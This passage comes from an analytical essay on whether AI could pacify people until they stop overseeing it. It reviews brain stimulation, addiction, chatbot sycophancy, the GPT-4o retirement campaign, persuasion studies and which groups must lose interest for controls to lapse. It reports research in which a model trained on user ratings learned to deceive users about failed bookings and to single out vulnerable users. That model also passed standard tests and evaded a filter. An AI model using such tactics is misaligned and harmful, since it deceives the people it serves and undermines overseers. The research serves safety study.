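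Motivation can also change without any feeling of pleasure. In a small study of people with depression, electrical stimulation of the nucleus accumbens produced no pleasure, and the patients usually couldn't tell whether it was on. One man remarked that he was in Cologne, had never seen its cathedral and meant to go. He went the day after his operation. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again, which she had last enjoyed 12 years earlier. Neither the patients nor an overseer would notice anything wrong. But the stimulation had given them new interests, which is nearly the opposite of pacifying them.

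Apathy comes closer to what the scenario requires. It is a recognised complication of surgery for Parkinson's disease, particularly when doctors reduce dopamine drugs afterwards. Someone who no longer acts on their own initiative is unlikely to investigate an AI system. But apathy is a lack of wanting and does not guarantee contentment, and an apathetic person may still press a button when a colleague tells them to or an alarm sounds.

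Lobotomy is an older and cruder precedent. In the 1950s, surgeons performed it on thousands of psychiatric patients, removing or disconnecting most of the prefrontal lobe. According to Berridge and Kringelbach, the patients' judgement suffered, but they seemed to keep most of their capacity for pleasure. Lobotomy is the closest real counterpart to the surgery in "With Folded Hands". It shows that people can lose some of the abilities that oversight requires and still enjoy themselves, but not that surgeons could remove a wish for control and leave the rest of the person unchanged.

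Stimulation most clearly improves how people feel by relieving suffering. Kringelbach has seen chronic pain lift dramatically when doctors switched on the current, and some patients with depression or anxiety have improved too. But stimulation has a mixed record as a general treatment for psychiatric illness, and at least two much-publicised trials for depression failed. Doctors succeed only some of the time in making unhappy, cooperative patients feel better, so making everyone content is a long way off.

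### Brain technology in 2026

Well over 100,000 people have received deep brain stimulators, most of them for movement disorders. The surgery is routine in specialist hospitals, but only a tiny share of the population has had it. Brain–computer interfaces such as Neuralink's have attracted more publicity, but far fewer people have them. They mostly read signals from the brain's outer layer so that paralysed people can control a computer, and they don't reach the circuits for wanting or liking.

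Older stimulators deliver the same current whatever the brain is doing. A *closed-loop* stimulator measures brain activity and adjusts the current in response. In February 2025, US regulators approved one for Parkinson's disease. In 2021, researchers in San Francisco reported on a woman with severe depression whose implant detected a pattern of brain activity linked to her symptoms and responded with short bursts of current. Her depression eased quickly. To build the device, the team had to spend days testing sites in her brain, and the pattern they found was specific to her.

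Closed-loop control matters for human wireheading because it removes the need for a person to judge how the patient is doing. In principle, software could keep someone in a chosen state as a thermostat keeps a room at a chosen temperature. But it would need a reliable measure of that state, and a signal that tracks one depressed patient's symptoms is very different from one that tracks whether people in general still care who makes decisions.

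Focused ultrasound can reach deep parts of the brain without opening the skull. Many beams pass through the head and meet at one point. At high intensity, they heat and destroy the tissue there, which doctors already do to treat tremor. *Magnetic Resonance-Guided Focused Ultrasound Surgery for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorders* considers the same method for psychiatric illness. At low intensity, ultrasound can temporarily change activity in deep regions without destroying them. That makes it the most plausible route to stimulation without surgery, but it is still experimental, and a person has to keep still under equipment aimed at their skull.

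Drugs are much easier to deliver than any of these. They travel in the blood, cross into the brain and bind to the right cells without anyone aiming them. Opioids act on the kind of receptors found in the hotspots for liking, but they also act on all other cells with those receptors, including those in the centres that control breathing, which is why overdoses kill. Turchin and Denkenberger cite about 49,000 opioid deaths in the United States in 2017. Stimulants are dangerous in another way. In a 1976 experiment, most monkeys that could inject themselves with cocaine or amphetamines for 23 hours a day died within five days.

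A safer drug than these could still fail to make people indifferent. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* argues that as addiction develops, users want the drug more but like it the same amount or less. There is little evidence that liking usually falls, so some users may keep enjoying the drug as much as ever. But they also become preoccupied with getting it, which means they still care what happens.

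### Reaching a whole population

Applying brain stimulation to society is an old idea. *Neurorights in History* recounts that in 1969 the Yale physiologist José Delgado subtitled his book on the subject "Toward a Psychocivilized Society". Valenstein replied in 1973 with *Brain Control*, which detailed how little control electrodes gave anyone over what a person thought or chose.

The operation alone would be a serious obstacle. Turchin and Denkenberger put its cost at $30,000 to $50,000, with a 3 per cent chance of bleeding in the brain and a 3 to 5 per cent chance of an infection that requires more surgery. Operating on everyone in a country of 60 million people would therefore cost $1.8 trillion to $3 trillion and cause about 1.8 million brain haemorrhages and up to 3 million infections. A very capable AI system might make surgery cheaper and safer, but the risks would have to fall by a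 large factor before the casualties stopped attracting attention.

The hardware also needs maintenance. *Centromedian–Parafascicular and Somatosensory Thalamic Deep Brain Stimulation*, a 2021 study of patients with chronic pain, followed 33 people with permanent implants for a little over five years on average. Eleven needed further surgery because of equipment problems. At that rate, about 20 million people in the country of 60 million would need repair surgery in the first five years or so, and a population that had lost interest in everything would do little of that work.

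Destroying brain tissue avoids the upkeep that stimulation requires. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* contrasts stimulation with lobotomy and similar operations, whose effects surgeons could not reverse. This is a drawback for doctors, but it would help an AI trying to keep people as it had made them. However, mistakes would also be permanent, and nobody knows of a brain area whose destruction would remove only the wish for control.

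Calibrating the stimulation for each person is harder than paying for the equipment and repairing it, because the same current affects people differently. Koivuniemi and Otto explain that neurosurgeons can't reliably predict what stimulation will do to a given patient, so they have to watch how the patient behaves. During some operations, the team looks for a reflexive smile. A machine that relied on this sign would have the same weakness as Hibbard's smile detector, because it would learn which current makes people smile, which may not be the one that makes them content.

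Brain stimulation can have effects that even careful doctors did not intend. Koivuniemi and Otto describe a man who received it for anxiety. He remained anxious but became less dependent on alcohol. Another patient, treated for obesity, kept gaining weight but did better on tests of verbal memory. Effects can also depend on surroundings. At some sites in the rat's nucleus accumbens, an injection that causes eager eating in a quiet, familiar room causes fear in a bright, noisy one. If human brains work similarly, stimulation that kept someone content at home might terrify them in a crowd.

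It is also unclear why anyone would submit. A system could use force, but people it had not yet reached would see what was happening to the others. A system that could operate on millions of people against their will would already have defeated them, so forced surgery on that scale makes sense mainly for a system like Williamson's humanoids.

A system that only wanted to avoid interference could operate on far fewer people. In *AI 2027*, a committee of ten decides whether Agent-4 keeps running, and ten operations would be much easier than 60 million. But colleagues and relatives might notice the change, and institutions can replace their members.

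An AI could also deceive people who already have implants. They agreed to treatment for a particular illness, but whoever controls the settings could change something else. Koivuniemi and Otto would call this mind control, which they define as stimulation that changes a person's behaviour when the person has not consented to that change and whoever controls the device intends it. The patient need not object or even notice. Even if laws on neurotechnology did not forbid this, it would work only on people with suitable implants, and the AI would have to find a setting that made each of them docile.

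Some of these obstacles are matters of cost and engineering, which advanced AI could reduce. Others have no known solution, even in outline. Nobody knows how to reach a healthy person's liking circuits selectively and safely, what pattern of activity corresponds to lasting contentment, or how to remove someone's interest in control without damaging much else. Turchin and Denkenberger list technologies that might one day help, including injectable "neural dust", particles that attach themselves to chosen cells, and viruses that carry genes for light-sensitive proteins into neurons. The last of these has some support from animal research, in which light aimed at genetically altered neurons in one hotspot doubled rats' liking for sweetness, but using any of these technologies to pacify people is conjecture.

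### Wireheading by choice

No one would need to force or deceive people who wanted to be wireheaded. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that technology keeps producing stronger and cheaper ways to stimulate the brain's reward system, and that one of them could spread faster than society learns to cope with it. AI could speed this up by tuning games, social networks or implants to each user's responses.

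Turchin and Denkenberger describe what an addictive thing would need to threaten civilisation, which most never do. It would be easy to use and would spread as knowledge, such as a recipe or a new setting for an implant people already had, so police could not cut off the supply. Users would have a reason to pass it on. It would seem harmless or even useful at first, and lead gradually to higher doses. The damage would appear only after many people had taken it up. A drug that killed quickly would frighten people off, and one that killed very slowly would give society time to adapt.

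One of Turchin and Denkenberger's more exotic examples is a gut bacterium engineered to produce a euphoric drug. If it escaped, carriers might willingly infect their friends. The more ordinary danger is that users would stop working, neglect their health and have fewer children, until a society could no longer maintain itself. Turchin and Denkenberger think wireheading is very unlikely to cause human extinction by itself, but believe it could contribute to a collapse that other dangers then made worse.

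Turchin and Denkenberger raise several objections to their own argument. Most people know that opiates exist, could obtain them and have no interest in trying them. People differ in how easily they become addicted, so it is hard to imagine everyone becoming addicted at once. People can also follow rules that override an immediate reward. Turchin and Denkenberger cite the suggestion that people using cocaine can stop to eat and sleep, whereas other primates have only limited control and rats have none. Over many generations, natural selection would favour those who resisted. A wide choice of pleasures may also offer some protection, since someone who moves between music, games, food and friends is living a fairly normal life.

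Selection is the weakest of these objections, because it works over generations and Turchin and Denkenberger are worried about what could happen within decades. In 2018 they expected that brain-stimulating technologies could multiply explosively within 10 to 30 years. The first of those decades is nearly over, and deep brain stimulation is still a hospital treatment for illness. The opioid crisis in the United States is better evidence for their concern, since it shows that a more potent product can spread faster than the response to it. The crisis killed a great many people, but the comparison is limited because most Americans never became addicted, and they demanded that the government act.

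Widespread voluntary wireheading could therefore weaken human oversight without ending the demand for it. Fewer people would be fit to check powerful AI systems, and there might be too few engineers and officials to run the institutions that do so. But some people would refuse the stimulation, many of them because they wanted to stay in charge of their own lives.

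## Chatbots that learn to please and the attachment they create

Chatbots avoid most of the obstacles to brain stimulation. They need no surgery, people start the conversations themselves, and the software can adapt to what each person types. They also reach far more people than any implant. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from April 2025, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

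### Training a chatbot on users' ratings

Developers usually train chatbots on the judgements of paid raters, but users' own ratings are free and plentiful. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of what can go wrong when chatbots are trained on user ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to make the best-rated kinds of reply more likely and the worst-rated kinds less likely, then ran another round with the updated model.

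The simulated users rewarded something harmful or false in each of four settings:

| Setting | What simulated users rated highly | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a habit such as drinking, gambling or theft | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Hearing that their ticket was booked, when the booking tool had failed | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
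| Advice | The chat that followed a risky choice they had enjoyed, such as trying smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users made that choice |
| Politics | Agreement with their opinions | Agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

Before this training, the model rarely did anything harmful outside the advice setting, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in larger models from another family, Gemma-2.

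The model mostly learned to exploit people as they already were. A therapy user who wanted permission to drink, for example, wanted it before the conversation began. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes, such as changes to a person's values. Only the advice setting has much in common with the conversion of Bob, because the chatbot's first reply there influenced what the user did, which then affected the later ratings.

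The conversations were also too short to test for a slow change in users, since the model wrote only one or two replies in each. Williams and colleagues tried planning horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. The experiment couldn't check the prediction, from the theory of influence incentives, that gradually softening users benefits a model mainly over long horizons.

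### Singling out vulnerable users

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population of users. Most now gave high ratings to sensible advice, but a minority, described as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, still rewarded it for encouraging them.

The model learned to identify vulnerable users even when they made up only 2 per cent of the population. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. In one pair of examples, it responded differently to two users who told almost identical stories but had different character traits. This happened even when no one was labelled as gullible, because the model could pick up other cues in a user's background.

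A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a small minority can be enough to make a model treat vulnerable users differently. Suppose ordinary users rate sensible advice at 0.8 and encouragement at 0.2, while vulnerable users rate them at 0.2 and 1. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, giving everyone sensible advice gets an average rating of 0.788, and giving everyone encouragement gets 0.216. A model that matches its reply to the user gets 0.804. That is only 0.016 higher than sensible advice for everyone, but training for higher ratings still favours it.

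This kind of targeting is hard to detect by testing. The manipulative models often scored much the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the difference in scores disappeared, because the test questions contained few of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

Reading the model's reasoning didn't solve the problem either. When Williams and colleagues had the trained model write out its thoughts before replying, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's message. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer, so an overseer who took it at face value could mistake an attempt to win a good rating for misguided kindness.

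### Why the safeguards partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75 per cent of the data. But it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the models safer than they were.

A second safeguard had another language model read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but it depended on that model recognising manipulation. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users might never realise that the chatbot had put them off the trip,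 whereas they would soon find out that a ticket didn't exist.

Filtering also failed in some conversations where the harm was easy to recognise. It removed most of the bad therapy conversations, but the model could still become harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

These experiments used simulated users whose tastes the experimenters had chosen. Williams and colleagues concede that some were unrealistic, but argue that the result matters as long as a small share of real people give ratings in a similar way, which is plausible. The result doesn't show how large that share is, or how a real person would change after months of such replies.

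In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested one of the preference models that Anthropic uses in training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited *disempowering* replies, ones that could distort a person's beliefs or take over their moral judgements or personal decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt 32 times, and the preference model chose the best answer. The chosen answers were not disempowering substantially more or less often than the rest. Unlike Williams and colleagues' simulated users, this preference model would therefore not push a chatbot towards such replies during training, but it would do little to discourage them.

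Researchers also need to separate how often a model tries to manipulate people from how often it succeeds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measures both in experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. Some of the participants' decisions have real stakes. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (November 2026) is about measuring and detecting manipulation aimed at vulnerable users, which ordinary tests had missed in 2024.

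### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI had a milder form of the same problem with GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't isolate the effect of the ratings. In its first statement, it had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

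OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but there was no specific test for sycophancy that could delay a release. Managers released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

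This is a small real example of pleased users weakening a check on an AI system. Their approval counted as evidence that the model was good, and it outweighed the doubts of the people whose job was to look for faults. The users had not lost interest in oversight, and nobody had asked them about it.

After spending two days watching how people used the model and what they said about it, OpenAI changed its instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. In its first statement, the company thanked the people who had spoken up. Flattery annoys people when it is obvious enough, which limits how flattering a company can make a chatbot by accident. A subtler change in tone might not have drawn these complaints.

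### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The software developer Willison (2025) noted that older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received the new one. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. Some people were grieving. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares reactions in Japanese and English, quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over losing "a friend of my heart".

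Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports other complaints that were unrelated to friendship. Developers found the new system worse at their work, and users resented the software that now chose which version of GPT-5 answered them. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restored GPT-4o for paying customers and promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

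In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. The company had introduced the switching as a safety measure, and it became another grievance for the campaign.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that this could be about 100,000 people. The percentage understates the model's appeal, because most users didn't pay for ChatGPT and so couldn't select the model.

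The second protest was larger than the first but didn't change the decision. In *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, Small (2026) reports that a petition to save GPT-4o gathered more than 21,000 signatures, and that several wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI named the model. BBC News' *She didn't expect to fall in love with a chatbot* (2026) follows Rae, who after a difficult divorce asked ChatGPT for advice on diet and skincare and fell in love with a character called Barry. Some users tried to build their own copies by training other software on GPT-4o's answers.

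OpenAI retired the model on schedule, but its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that software developers could still use it through the company's programming interface. The campaign continued. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes an October proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that people could run it themselves. By then, OpenAI was about to withdraw the oldest version from the programming interface too.

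### What the campaigners wanted

Two studies of posts on X give some idea of the campaigners' motives. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other tasks. These figures include the 6 per cent that did both.

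*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a clear reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or an emotional bond, 31 per cent its style and the quality of its answers, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count towards two reasons.

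These figures describe the most active campaigners. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and the accounts in Wu's collection averaged about ten posts each. Neither study includes people who missed GPT-4o but said nothing, or people who switched happily. Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts.

In the replacement test described at the beginning, people who merely depend on a system accept a substitute that works as well, while attached people refuse it. The switch to GPT-5 was close to a real trial of this test. Many campaigners refused GPT-5, but some of them thought it worked less well, so their refusal doesn't prove attachment. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, disputes the common complaint that the newer ones had lost their empathy.

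The GPT-4o case resembles human wireheading only in that people campaigned against the removal of an AI model, partly because they were attached to it. OpenAI could switch the model off throughout, did so twice, and chose to reverse the first decision. There is no evidence that GPT-4o tried to cause the protest. The campaigners also cared who made the decisions. Lai found that posts describing a forced loss of choice were linked to protests about rights, and many users were angry because a company had decided for them.

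However, the campaigners wanted control over access to a model they loved, which is different from wanting people to supervise it. A campaigner could demand more power for users and still oppose every attempt to make the model safer. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to resist its retirement, and who argued that this makes attachment a safety concern.

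Attachment can also preserve a model's traits without the model planning it. The first protest kept GPT-4o available to paying users for six more months. OpenAI then used the feedback in designing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more warmth and a choice of personalities. If companies repeatedly retire models that nobody misses and copy the ones that people protest to keep, later models will tend to be harder to give up. This would be the drift version of the scenario, with customers selecting the traits.

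### Loneliness and dependence

Researchers can't tell from protest posts how a chatbot affects its average user, so they randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to none, and compare them afterwards.

Talking to a companion chatbot can make people feel less lonely in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, found that it helped about as much as talking to another person and more than watching online videos. Results from longer trials have been less encouraging.

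In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the chatbot had made no significant difference to people's social health or relationships. Those who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were more likely to say it had affected their social lives. With so few participants, the trial could have missed a small effect, but it is evidence against a large one at that level of use.

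In a larger trial, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks (Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They varied whether people typed or spoke, how expressive the chatbot's voice was, and whether the conversations were personal. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent. The voice versions seemed to do better than text at first, but their advantage shrank among heavy users.

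The most quoted finding from that trial is that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have talked to it more, so this finding doesn't show that heavy use causes loneliness. The trial also can't show what would have happened without a chatbot, because everyone in it had one.

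In trials with 3,532 people, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly (*Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships*, 2025). People enjoyed the chatbot most and became most attached to it when it sought a relationship moderately, and they found it less appealing when it did so very strongly. After a month, people showed signs of continuing to want the chatbot, but using it had brought no detectable benefit to their emotional or social health.

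That combination resembles the distinction neuroscientists draw between wanting and liking. A chatbot can become hard to give up without making its user's life any better. If so, attachment is easier to produce than contentment, and an attached user may remain as lonely or dissatisfied as before.

### Flattery and judgement

Sycophancy can affect how people judge their own conduct. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared 11 leading models with human advisers in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

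Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about a quarter more in the right and were about a tenth less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

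In experiments with 3,285 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar effect on political opinions (*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, 2025). A short conversation with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain. A chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect, but people enjoyed it less. They tended to see the agreeable one as unbiased.

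These results are evidence that real people reward a chatbot for replies that worsen their judgement, which Williams and colleagues could not show with simulated users. The effects followed single conversations, and nobody yet knows whether they build up over years of use or wear off as people get used to being flattered.

Instead of becoming indifferent, people whom a chatbot has made surer of their opinions may fight harder for them, including the opinion that people should control AI. Flattery would help to end oversight only if it made people overconfident about the chatbot itself, or if they began to let it make judgments for them.

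### Political persuasion

A chatbot can also try to change a person's opinions instead of agreeing with them. In the largest study so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale. In the conversations the researchers followed up, somewhat more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

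Extra training for persuasion increased a model's persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had similarly found in 2024 that messages aimed at particular readers persuaded them no better than general ones. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

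Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to move. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, tested chatbots before the 2024 American presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

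Such effects are large by the standards of political advertising and could decide a close election, but they are far from control over what people think. The participants had agreed to hear one side of an argument, and in ordinary politics the other side can use chatbots too. To turn a population against oversight, an AI system would need an advantage its opponents couldn't copy, such as control of most of the chatbots people use.

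The experiments also measured changes of opinion, which are only part of what human wireheading requires. If a chatbot argues someone out of supporting a safety rule, that person still has a view about the rule and can hear a counterargument later, while a person who has stopped caring would not bother to listen to either side.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments last weeks at most and depend on what researchers ask people to do. Sharma and colleagues instead studied what people were already doing, in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers used Claude models to analyse the conversations so that they didn't need to read them themselves. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of Claude's severity ratings were within one level of people's ratings on a four-level scale.

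Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* if their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what somebody truly values, so the study mostly measures *potential*, meaning conversations that could easily disempower the user in one of these ways. The potential is greater when a user has the chatbot write every message to a romantic partner and sends each one unchanged than when a user asks whether to send a message that evening and then decides alone.

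Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or invented information, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

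A smaller number of conversations showed signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent, users had adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018 per cent, they had done something against their values, typically sending a message Claude had drafted, and many regretted it at once. The study found no confirmed case of a person's values being replaced, although that would be the hardest change to see in a single conversation.

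Some users called the chatbot "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and wrote that it knew better than they did. Others couldn't decide whether to shower or eat first without consulting it. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user had lost or rejected other sources of support. In most of the rest, the user still had some help from other people, and the chatbot filled the gaps.

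This is the closest example in the data to people giving up control. But these people were giving up control of their own lives, often in a crisis, and many were distressed. Several kept returning to the chatbot after saying they meant to act independently. They are more like the patient with the stimulator dial than the cheerful citizens of a pacified society.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when users had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values, because they often knew that something had gone wrong. A system trained on such ratings would therefore learn to avoid the harms that people notice, and could receive more reward for the ones they don't.

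The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Newer models may have behaved differently, people may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different users may have started giving ratings. The data come from only one company's product. They also track conversations rather than individual people, so they can't show whether anyone became more dependent over time.

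### From attachment to indifference

Researchers have measured more extreme opinions, less willingness to apologise and attachment to a particular product, but none of these studies measured whether people who use chatbots lose interest in who controls AI. A person could show all three effects and still insist that somebody be able to switch the system off.

Researchers could test directly whether attachment makes people oppose pausing a chatbot. They could give some people a warm companion chatbot for a year and others a plain one, then ask both groups to vote on pausing their chatbot for a safety inspection. To separate attachment from indifference, they could also ask about pausing a different company's system. Attached people would object only to losing their own chatbot, whereas indifferent people wouldn't care about either inspection. If the two groups voted alike, the claim that attachment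 has this effect would look much weaker, at least for current chatbots.

So far, conversation looks like a more credible route to influence than electrodes, because it has changed the beliefs and decisions of far more ordinary users than surgeons could operate on. It has led a few people to obey a chatbot, made a larger group willing to fight to keep one, and caused small average shifts in everyone else. The people most devoted to GPT-4o spent more than a year writing petitions, studying its technical versions and arguing with the company that owned it, which suggests that they still cared who was in charge.

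## How contentment could end the demand for oversight

An AI system's controls would go unused only if the people who can operate them no longer wanted to, and nobody who still cared about oversight could overrule or replace those people. Whether contentment ends oversight therefore depends on which people become content, as well as how many.

### Who would have to lose interest

Five groups can restrain an AI system in a typical democracy:

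| Group | What they can do | Whose loss of interest would stop them doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Pause the system or shut it down | All of them if any one may act alone, or just one if all must agree |
| Company board | Order a shutdown or dismiss managers | Half the directors |
| Regulators | Inspect the system or suspend its licence | The few officials who decide, or the inspectors they rely on |
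| Legislators | Pass laws and fund regulators | Half the members of one chamber |
| Voters | Replace legislators | The minority whose vote depends on the issue |

The number of people who would have to lose interest in control depends heavily on the rule for using it. Suppose a company has ten operators, each with only a one-in-ten chance of still being willing to shut the system down. If any of them may do it alone, the chance that at least one would is 65 per cent. If six must agree, the chance falls to about 1 in 7,000. Both figures assume that the operators lose interest independently. If all ten rely on the same AI assistant, whatever makes one lose interest may affect the others too, and having ten operators then gives much less protection.

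Small committees can be decisive, as in *AI 2027*, where the 6–4 vote on Agent-4 would have gone the other way if two members had changed sides.

Voters are by far the largest group, but oversight could lapse without most of them changing their minds. Suppose a legislator leads her opponent by 4 percentage points, and 3 per cent of voters support her but would switch to her opponent over AI oversight. Losing them would turn her lead into a 2-point defeat, so she has good reason to listen to them. If they lost interest, she could safely ignore the issue, even if most other voters still told pollsters they favoured oversight.

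Groups lower in the table can also correct a lapse higher up. Directors can replace an operator within a day, whereas voters may have to wait years for an election. A lapse among operators is therefore most dangerous in an emergency. Voters who lapse cause harm more slowly, by no longer putting pressure on everyone else.

Indifference to an AI system and attachment to it can have opposite effects. If a system's licence expired every year unless the board renewed it, completely indifferent directors might let it expire, while directors who were attached to the system would renew it.

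### Tocqueville's mild despotism

Voters may keep all their formal powers but lose the habits they need to use them. The French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville gave the classic description of this in the second part of *Democracy in America* (1840). He imagined citizens who live apart from one another, absorbed in small pleasures and their own families and friends. A government above them keeps them safe, manages their main concerns and willingly works for their happiness, provided that it alone decides what that is.

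Parents look after children to prepare them for adulthood, but this government keeps its citizens in "perpetual childhood". It covers society with small, complicated rules that even energetic and original people can't get past, and it seldom forces anyone to do anything.

This kind of rule can coexist with elections. People want to be led and also want to be free, so they elect their guardians and take comfort in having chosen them. Tocqueville thought an occasional vote would not stop such people from gradually losing the ability to think and act for themselves, and that they would then choose their rulers badly. He considered freedom more necessary in small matters than in great ones, because small acts of obedience happen every day and wear down a person's will.

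Tocqueville had no measurements to support his claim that people who stop making small decisions become worse at large ones, but researchers could test it. The Claude users who asked the chatbot's permission for everyday choices had given up the kind of freedom he cared about most. Nobody has shown that such people become worse at choosing a government.

Tocqueville called a state that is free at the top and despotic everywhere else a "short-lived monster". He expected incompetent voters and bad rulers to ruin it soon, after which the nation would either create freer institutions or submit to a single master. A competent AI administration might remove one cause of that collapse. If services kept improving, people might never suffer the bad government that would make them want a change.

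The government Tocqueville described likes its citizens to think only of enjoyment, but it doesn't alter them to make them think that way. Tocqueville thought social equality had already prepared them to accept such a government. In deliberate pacification, by contrast, an AI system sets out to change people who would otherwise resist.

### Losing influence without anyone planning it

People could also lose control without any ruler or AI system wanting them to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to keep them going. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders.

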